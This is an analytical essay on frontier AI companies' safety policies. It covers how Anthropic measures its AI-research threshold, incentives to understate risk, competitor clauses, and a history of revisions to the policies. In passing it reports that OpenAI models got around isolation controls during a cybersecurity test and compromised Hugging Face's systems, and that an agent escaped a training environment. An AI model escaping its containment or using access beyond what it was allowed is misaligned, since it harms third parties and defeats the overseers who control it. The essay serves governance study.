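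This is more demanding than it sounds. If AI speeds up only the algorithms and computing power still grows 3-fold that year, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold overall, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Measuring the rate is harder than defining it. Over six months, normal progress in this example would be 3-fold and doubled progress would be 9-fold. A measurement of 5-fold that could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction would be consistent with both. Anthropic tries to convert each model's improvement into an equivalent increase in computing power. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year, but it had low confidence in the estimate and called the work early-stage.

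The comparison also needs a baseline from before AI contributed much to research, and that period is getting further in the past. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. In the same update it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

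Before 2026 Anthropic relied mostly on an easier question, whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4 clearly could not. It was well below the bar on most of the relevant tests, and all the researchers surveyed agreed. But one of the earlier warning tests, which asked the model to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, was already too easy to rule anything out.

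By February 2026 the harder tests had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a suite of research tasks, where Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. It also reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in another suite. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, relying heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They reported that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work alone and lacked the context to set priorities.

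METR (2026) reviewed this part of the February report and found the argument inadequate. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and because its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR added that AI could substantially speed up research well before it replaced every researcher. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

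Anthropic's later assessments reached the same conclusion with less support from tests. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as well below its human engineers and on the expected trendline. In July, it found Claude Opus 5 "not close" to substituting for its research staff. Anthropic was more hesitant in its August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the loss of confidence to the models saturating the best task-based tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to be informative.

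As Anthropic's models came closer to the threshold, the tests that could have shown they were below it stopped working, and the company relied more on the judgement of its own staff.

### How costly triggers can distort the answer

The staff who decide whether a threshold has been crossed work for a company that may lose a great deal if it has. Under the version of Anthropic's RSP in force until February 2026, the highest thresholds required security that Karnofsky believed the company could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He wrote that he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

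Karnofsky's testimony deserves some weight because it is not flattering to his employer. But he led the rewrite that removed those consequences, so he had a reason to emphasise the harm they did. He also advised on the policy while Anthropic was making the decisions he now defends.

Pressure of this kind can bias a result even if everyone is honest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a test flags 80% of models that are past a threshold and wrongly flags 20% of models that are not. If a flag would mean a pause, staff will want to check it, so they might repeat the test after every flag and declare the threshold crossed only if three tests in a row flag the model. If the errors are independent, they will catch only 51% of models that are past the threshold (0.8³).

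| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first result | 20% | 20% |
| Recheck only the flags, and require three in a row | 49% | 1% |
| Always run three tests and follow the majority | 10% | 10% |

Each extra check in the second row prevents false alarms, but the process is biased because nobody rechecks a reassuring result. Running the same three tests on every model would halve both kinds of error.

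Anthropic's first policy had this asymmetry built in, because it let staff replace a test that triggered too early but had no matching procedure for one that failed to trigger when it should have. The two main cases since then fit the same pattern. In May 2025, when its safeguards were ready, Anthropic treated a score on the safe side of its cutoff as too close to the cutoff to trust. In February 2026, it set aside a score on the wrong side of a cutoff and relied on a survey instead.

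Still, two cases are weak evidence, and the second has an innocent explanation. METR, which had no stake in the model, reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6. Crossing the entry-level threshold would also have required fairly little of Anthropic: security it already claimed to have and an argument that the model was not pursuing dangerous goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. The pressure Karnofsky describes applied mainly to higher thresholds, and no public record shows how Anthropic's staff debated those.

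### Three possible remedies

Anthropic tried to fix this by making the consequences milder. Crossing the research threshold no longer triggers an automatic pause. Instead, heavily redacted Risk Reports must get outside review, and some promises to delay, which depend on competitors, take effect. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest about whether the threshold has been crossed when less depends on the answer.

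Some evidence suggests that he is right. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. Zvi (2026), who had been sceptical of these reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong and that the company revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. The statement that Mythos 5.1 could help to make known weapons is weaker evidence, because the safeguards for that threshold were already running, so the admission had few consequences for the company.

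However, a company's framework is only one source of pressure on its risk assessments. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and prompt policymakers to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Softer consequences in the RSP don't reduce this incentive to understate risk, and they also mean that an accurate assessment has less effect on what the company does.

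Outside evaluators have no such stake, unless the way the company chooses or pays them gives them one. METR's review shows what they can add. METR caught the miscounted answer, and by its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) it had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR's own tests also supported a conclusion that Anthropic's evidence could not. But METR published its review in May, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out, so the review could correct the record but could not change the release decision.

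Another weakness of Version 3.4 is that it requires outside review only if Anthropic has both concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and heavily redacted the report. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, which is the error that pressure would produce, no outside review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews.

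The remaining option is triggers that anyone with access to the records could check, such as the computing power used in training or the share of code that AI writes. These leave little room for interpretation, but they can be poor measures of danger. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Crossing a threshold set at 80% of code would have signaled a dramatic acceleration that the company did not otherwise observe.

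Crude triggers are more useful when the consequences of crossing them are minor. A false alarm that leads to a pause could cost billions of dollars, whereas one that leads to an outside review takes up some staff time. A company could therefore commit to an independent assessment whenever the share of its code or research produced by AI passes a fixed level, and base larger decisions, such as whether to pause, on the findings. Anthropic's policy says that earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding consequences may be sensible, but version 3.4 does not set any for automated research.

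## Exceptions and conditions on what competitors do

An exception in a company's framework can let it proceed without breaking its commitments, even if it accepts that its model has crossed a threshold and it lacks the safeguards the framework calls for. Many of these exceptions are competitor clauses, which relax or trigger a commitment depending on what rivals do.

### Four kinds of exception

An emergency exception suspends the rules in a crisis. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one for an "extreme emergency".

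A rival-release clause lets a company lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that in that case "we may adjust our requirements".

Some companies measure marginal risk, which is the risk their model adds to what other models already pose. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, reserved its highest threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An unchanged model could be over that threshold in January and under it in June if a rival released an equally capable one in between. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk this way and warned that it could weaken standards across the industry.

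Finally, some commitments apply only if other companies act similarly. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors "as far as we can tell", based on its best efforts to assess them. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

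The 2023 exception was narrow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes its example, in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably lead to imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with a strong model and weak filters would not have qualified.

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause was in a footnote, but Williams and Freund point out that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

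Version 3, which dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. In Anthropic's current text, version 3.4, there are three:

| Situation | Evidence required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
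| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

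"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research. By August 2026, Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models had crossed it. Even past that threshold, neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one rival is careless. The word "all" also makes the second promise hard to trigger. If four rivals are close, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's safeguards, it has only a 41% chance of getting that evidence about all four (0.8⁴).

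Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversed baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under version 2, it had to keep its safeguards in that case, because it could relax them only if it had reason to believe that a rival was careless. Under version 3.4, it can proceed, because it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

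The new policy is stricter about disclosure, though. If Anthropic finds that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must explain this in its Risk Report. The report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report instead of just receiving it.

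### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause in April 2025. It would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the framework itself, OpenAI also promises to share information to validate the claim that its safeguards are more protective.

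Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, but the conditions make it more restrictive than it sounds. If two companies both adopted it, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. The conditions would restrict OpenAI much less if a third company had no such rule and almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards a long way and still be more protective, and only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it.

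The clause is in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August, so the clause may be changed or removed.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified its new approach with an argument that has three steps:

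1. The risk to society depends on all AI developers, not just one.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events.
3. A promise to hold back whatever others do can therefore increase the total risk.

Risk depends on what every company does, and how much one company's restraint reduces it depends on the type of danger. Suppose a careful company's models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have a 10% chance. If the danger is a terrorist looking for help, he will use the less protected model, so the risk is roughly 10% whether or not the careful company pauses. If the danger is an accident inside either company, and accidents are independent, the total risk is 13.6% when both proceed (1 − 0.96 × 0.90) and 10% when the careful company pauses. In that case,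 the pause lowers the total by 3.6 percentage points, almost all of the careful company's 4%.

An accident of this kind happened in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around their isolation controls during a cybersecurity test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better isolation at OpenAI could have prevented this whatever its competitors did. The argument is therefore a much better justification for weaker filters against misuse than for weaker control of a company's own models.

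A lone pause hands the lead to less careful companies only if rivals are close behind, the pause is long enough for them to catch up, and they are in fact less careful. The difference in care can be tiny on paper. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks almost identical scores.

OpenAI's experience shows that a leading company can stop some of its work for a while without waiting for its rivals. The company slowed work on Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a further pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". But pauses of this length are weak evidence about the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared the old policy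 would require, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

Even if a pause gives a rival the lead, it increases the total risk only if it makes the rival sufficiently more dangerous. In the example of independent accidents, the rival's risk would have to rise from 10% to more than 13.6%. This could happen if the rival had relied on the careful company's safety research, or if the careful company would have used its position to win regulation. But a rival with no close competitor might also slow down. Unconditional restraint can backfire, which is a good reason not to promise it in every circumstance. That doesn't mean a particular pause would backfire, so a company that relies on this argument should have to estimate the effect.

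### Objections and Karnofsky's replies

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would be a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could spur others to act on the collective problem. They argue that Anthropic would not get the same reaction by admitting to high risk in a report and justifying deployment anyway.

Karnofsky replies that a pause in the grey zone would convince few people and mostly help competitors. He adds that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a draw. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough to commit to pausing in advance.

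A month after OpenAI announced its slowdown, AI executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This doesn't settle whether the slowdown prompted their appeals, because the Hugging Face break-in had also become public by then and might have caused the same alarm on its own.

Another objection is that every company can reason this way. Anthropic worries that responsible developers will fall behind, and OpenAI now argues for shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind. Each presumably counts itself among the careful ones. If they all proceed because someone worse might win, none of them will stop. Judging releases by marginal risk has a similar problem. Suppose each company accepts any release that adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. Ten such releases can raise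 the risk to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰) without any company exceeding its limit.

Karnofsky answers that conditional wording concedes little. He does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he expects a company that made the promise only for appearances to abandon it once it became a burden. He may be right about long pauses. But publicly abandoning a promise does a company some harm, and a competitor clause can reduce that harm.

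Companies also help create the political conditions they cite. Williams and Freund argue that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In early 2026, they judged that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Karnofsky treats the lack of political interest as disappointing but not new. He thinks regulators can at least learn from the rewritten policy that companies cannot keep the risks low without their help.

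This reply explains why the company is honest about its limits, but it doesn't show whether the company has done enough to change them. The company's lobbying is better evidence of that. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. An outsider could check whether a company that blames weak regulation has also worked to weaken particular bills.

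### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. The numbers show how much each company values each outcome, counting both safety and profits.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

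Here each company wants to do whatever the other does. A gets 4 instead of 3 from holding back if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 from proceeding if B proceeds. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from proceeding. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Two companies that both want restraint could end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

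A mutual condition can solve this problem, depending on its wording. Suppose both companies are holding back and neither can see what the other is doing. If each promised to hold back *unless* it has strong evidence that the other is proceeding, both keep holding back and get 4. If each promised to hold back *only if* it has strong evidence that the other is holding back, both proceed and get 2. OpenAI's clause resembles the "unless" version, while Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the "only if" version.

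The "unless" version is riskier if a company can gain by cheating. Suppose that proceeding alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would dominate the market. Each company then does better by proceeding whatever the other does, although both would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If A promised unconditionally to hold back, B would do better by proceeding. A conditional promise can still work if A is likely enough to discover the cheating early enough to respond. If the probability of this is *q*, B expects 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) from cheating and 4 from holding back, so B does better by holding back when *q* is more than one third.

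Karnofsky thinks the real situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies near the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If B valued racing at 5 even when A was racing too, and valued mutual restraint at only 4, it would reject mutual restraint. Only an outside force such as regulation could then change B's decision, because B would race whatever conditions A attached to its own conduct.

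### Whether companies can see each other's safeguards

All of this depends on what the companies can observe about each other. A company can test a rival's public filters by buying access and trying to get past them, but it cannot easily tell how well the rival protects its model weights or which models it uses internally. Karnofsky acknowledges this difficulty. He expects little benefit or harm from Anthropic's promises about competitors, which he sees mainly as a signal of intentions. He expects that if Anthropic could show its own models were safe, it would publish the evidence or offer it to rivals privately.

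False alarms could also make the restraint collapse, even if both companies kept to it. If A has a 10% chance each quarter of wrongly concluding that B has cheated, it has a 57% chance of doing so at least once in two years (1 − 0.9⁸). This is a good reason to require a company to confirm rigorously that a rival has dropped its safeguards.

The companies have begun to discuss how they might monitor one another. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI uses it as a rough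 measure of general ability.

Such a shared measure would help companies see how capable a rival's model was, but not how well the rival had protected it. A week later, OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* and added that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin, they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles these details, a company that promises to hold back if its rivals do can usually say it isn't sure that they are holding back.

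### What makes an exception testable

An exception is testable if an outsider can tell when a company is using it and whether its conditions are met.

The company must publicly declare that it is using the exception, ideally before it acts. Otherwise an outsider who sees weak safeguards cannot tell whether the company has used the exception or broken the rule. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge this publicly. Anthropic's disclosure rule is weaker because it applies only if the company determines that the industry-wide risk is high. If Anthropic considers the risk uncertain, it can take competitors into account without triggering the rule.

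The declaration must also come with evidence. It should identify the rival's model, the missing safeguard, and the tests that revealed the problem, and explain why relaxing the company's own rules would add little to the risk. An independent reviewer could examine any details that are too sensitive to publish. The explanation matters because, as Williams and Freund point out, a company that wants to use such a clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

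Finally, the exception needs to limit which safeguards the company may relax, how far, and for how long. OpenAI's clause sets a minimum by requiring the company to stay more protective than the rival, but it has no expiry date, so a company could keep its safeguards low after the rival had fixed the problem.

A testable clause might let a company reduce the checks on users of one model for 90 days if independent testers confirm that a named rival offers the same dangerous capability without filters. The company would publish the testers' findings on the first day and restore the full checks after 90 days unless the testers confirmed that the rival still had no filters. If the company had published no findings, anyone who discovered that the checks had been reduced would know that it had broken its commitment.

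## Revising a commitment: documented cases and how to judge them

If a company can rewrite its own policy, the policy constrains it only as far as rewriting would hurt the company, which could happen through bad press, staff resignations, lost customers or questions from regulators. Suppose this harm would add up to $500 million, and a pause under the policy would cost $5 billion. A company that cared only about money would follow any rule that cost less than $500 million to follow, but it would rewrite the policy before it paused.

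Revising a commitment early usually draws less criticism than revising it late. Dropping a pause rule the day after an alarming test result would cause a scandal, but dropping it a year earlier might look like a routine update. A company that expects trouble therefore has a reason to revise in advance.

But revisions can also be improvements. The first frameworks relied on guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that never revised its framework would still be relying on guesses from 2023.

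### Six things to check

Outsiders can check most of the following from published documents:

1. How soon would the old text have applied?
2. Which way did the revision go? It loosens the policy if it permits something the old text forbade, and tightens it if it forbids something the old text permitted. Long revisions usually do both.
3. What reasons did the company give, and are they specific enough to check?
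4. Who approved the revision, and could anyone without a financial stake have blocked it?
5. How much notice did the company give before the new text took effect?
6. Did the company state plainly what it may now do that it could not do before?

When a company revises a commitment just before the old rule would apply, the timing justifies a closer look at its reasons but doesn't prove that the revision is self-serving. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of self-serving revisions come in the month before the old rule would apply, and that 30% of honest ones do too, because staff read a rule most closely when they are about to use it. An observer who started at even odds should then put the probability that a revision made in that month is self-serving at 73% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3)).

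As in 2023, Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot block them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the company does not have to give advance notice. In the update log on Anthropic's website, every entry from version 2.0 to version 3.3 has the date the new text took effect.

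### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024, about seven months before the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic attributed the changes to a year of experience and to risk management practices in other high-consequence industries.

The new version loosened several rules. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests. It also dropped the requirement that tests trigger well before the danger point, because it did not think the science could support a precise buffer. It stopped promising that its baseline security would protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs. But it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, and began requiring a positive argument that each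 model was far enough below the thresholds.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy let staff choose specific tests, which the board had previously approved in advance. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the old procedure. That is plausible, but the change also made later revisions less visible, because replacing a test no longer requires a public change to the policy.

Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests late, replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used tests in one area that were not designed to establish the required buffer. In at least three of these cases, the new version relaxed or clarified the rule Anthropic had missed. A sceptic could say that Anthropic changed the rules to make them easier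 to meet, but outsiders would probably not have discovered the shortfalls without its disclosure.

Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, is a better example of incomplete disclosure. On its website, Anthropic called the changes minor and said it had added a weapons threshold, split its AI research threshold in two, and promised to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It mentioned only in the changelog at the back of the policy that it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

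Fifty-two days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3, roughly when the old commitment would have required tests for ASL-4. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into levels. The practical loss may have been small, because Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections and concluded that it did not. But someone who read only the website would not have known that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise.

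Version 2.2, released on 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, amended a footnote about which thieves Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so Anthropic could now meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights for their own reasons.

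Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any question, than through theft. It also thought that very few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because one thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

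Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met the old standard on 22 May 2025. If it did, the amendment was harmless, but if it did not, the amendment spared the company from having to delay Opus 4 or break its policy. An internal security assessment from early May would show whether Anthropic met the standard.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with the public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In a comparison of the two versions, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that this implied Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that standard. Version 3.0 contains no such commitment.

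The old policy also described safeguards for the next two safety levels, though Anthropic never clearly defined the second, and the new policy covers only the first. Anthropic had committed to the ASL-4 security standard, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. That standard is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but the omission looks worse in hindsight because six months later OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its own model.

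Anthropic merged its two thresholds for AI research into one by dropping the lower one, for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It kept the threshold for dramatic acceleration, initially worded as the ability to "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic now recommends that the industry make a strong argument of this kind, but only at the higher threshold, and it no longer promises to make one itself.

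The timing of the merger is suspicious because it removed the lower threshold two weeks after Anthropic reported, on 10 February, that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. However, crossing it would have placed a fairly small burden on Anthropic. If Anthropic was trying to escape a burden, the much heavier requirements at the higher levels are a more likely motive, and the company openly gave those as a reason for the rewrite.

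In return, Anthropic must now publish the regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also made some commitments that do not depend on what competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and added a category for the risk that an AI system sabotages important work.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and some requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. For example, the think tank RAND considers its most demanding security standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply,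 but decided this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It also made the collective-action argument about a careful company pausing alone.

Anthropic explained its reasons for the change more plainly than the change itself. The announcement discusses the separation of company plans from industry recommendations at length but never uses the word "pause". In his own essay that month, Karnofsky called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic has published redlines (marked-up comparisons with the previous text) for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have listed the withdrawn promises on one page.

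### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted to version 3.0 rather negatively, then became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer breaks a prominent promise. They also expect some companies to use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

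In the policy's favour, Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They also value the policy's coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to them. They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

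Their central argument is a comparison of three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment but used its exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the commitment and explain why.

But Anthropic had other options. For example, it could have promised to pause for up to three months while outside reviewers examined its case for proceeding. That would have been far less burdensome than an indefinite pause, and it would still have ruled out some actions. Williams and Freund themselves suggest similar measures, including minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. So their argument supports dropping an unlimited promise,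 but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to replace it with so few restrictions on deployment.

### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified the AI research threshold. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is probably harder to double.

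Version 3.2, from 29 April, is the clearest case of tightening. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". That reason is too general for an outsider to check.

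Version 3.4, from 8 July, strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic must now disclose when it redacts something from a public Risk Report. But it only has to share the unredacted version with 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. This weakens a safeguard, because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic attributed the smaller group to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Reports can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which gives staff more time to be thorough but makes the reports less current.

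Version 3.4 also specified that a speed-up does not count towards the AI research threshold if other factors cancel it out. Like version 3.1, it therefore resolved an ambiguity in a way that would make the crossing come later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect.

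Later events count against the suspicion that Anthropic was defining the threshold to put it out of reach. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, when it could have waited until it observed the doubling. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

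However, Anthropic disclosed the decision poorly. It announced the determination in an amendment to its share prospectus, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had handled changes to the policy's text better, including a section on recent changes in its August Risk Report. It also archives old Roadmap goals, with their original wording and target dates, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so readers can see whether it has lowered a target.

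On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released the models o3 and o4-mini the next day. The new version loosened the policy in at least two ways, by adding the rival-release clause and by dropping persuasion as a risk category. The first version barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI had rated several recent models Medium, one level below High. It said it would handle persuasion through other policies, which the framework does not govern.

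OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, just when the old text might have applied to Astra. The timing is very bad, but the rewrite could still be an improvement, because the old framework had no standard for protecting a Critical model. One way to judge the rewrite is to check whether the new text would have forbidden anything OpenAI did with Astra that month.

Google DeepMind has both tightened and loosened its commitments. Its second framework, from February 2025, was stricter than the first because it required approval of the safety case before general release. Version 3.0, from September 2025, made updates to safety cases optional, but added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to some large-scale internal uses of models.

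xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but took until August. It did give readers six months to criticise the draft, far more notice than Anthropic has given for any version. Meta has less need to revise its rules, because its highest threshold depends on marginal risk, and a competitor's release can relax what the framework requires without any change to the text.

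| Revision | Timing | Direction | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Seven months before ASL-3 | Mixed | Specific | Full changelog |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 52 days before ASL-3 | Mixed | Specific | Dropped promise only in the changelog |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Eight days before ASL-3 | Looser | Specific, open to dispute | Changelog and redline |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Two weeks after a warning about one threshold | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Detailed | Long explanation, no redline |
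| Anthropic 3.1 | Threshold not yet close | Slightly looser | Specific | Changelog and redline |
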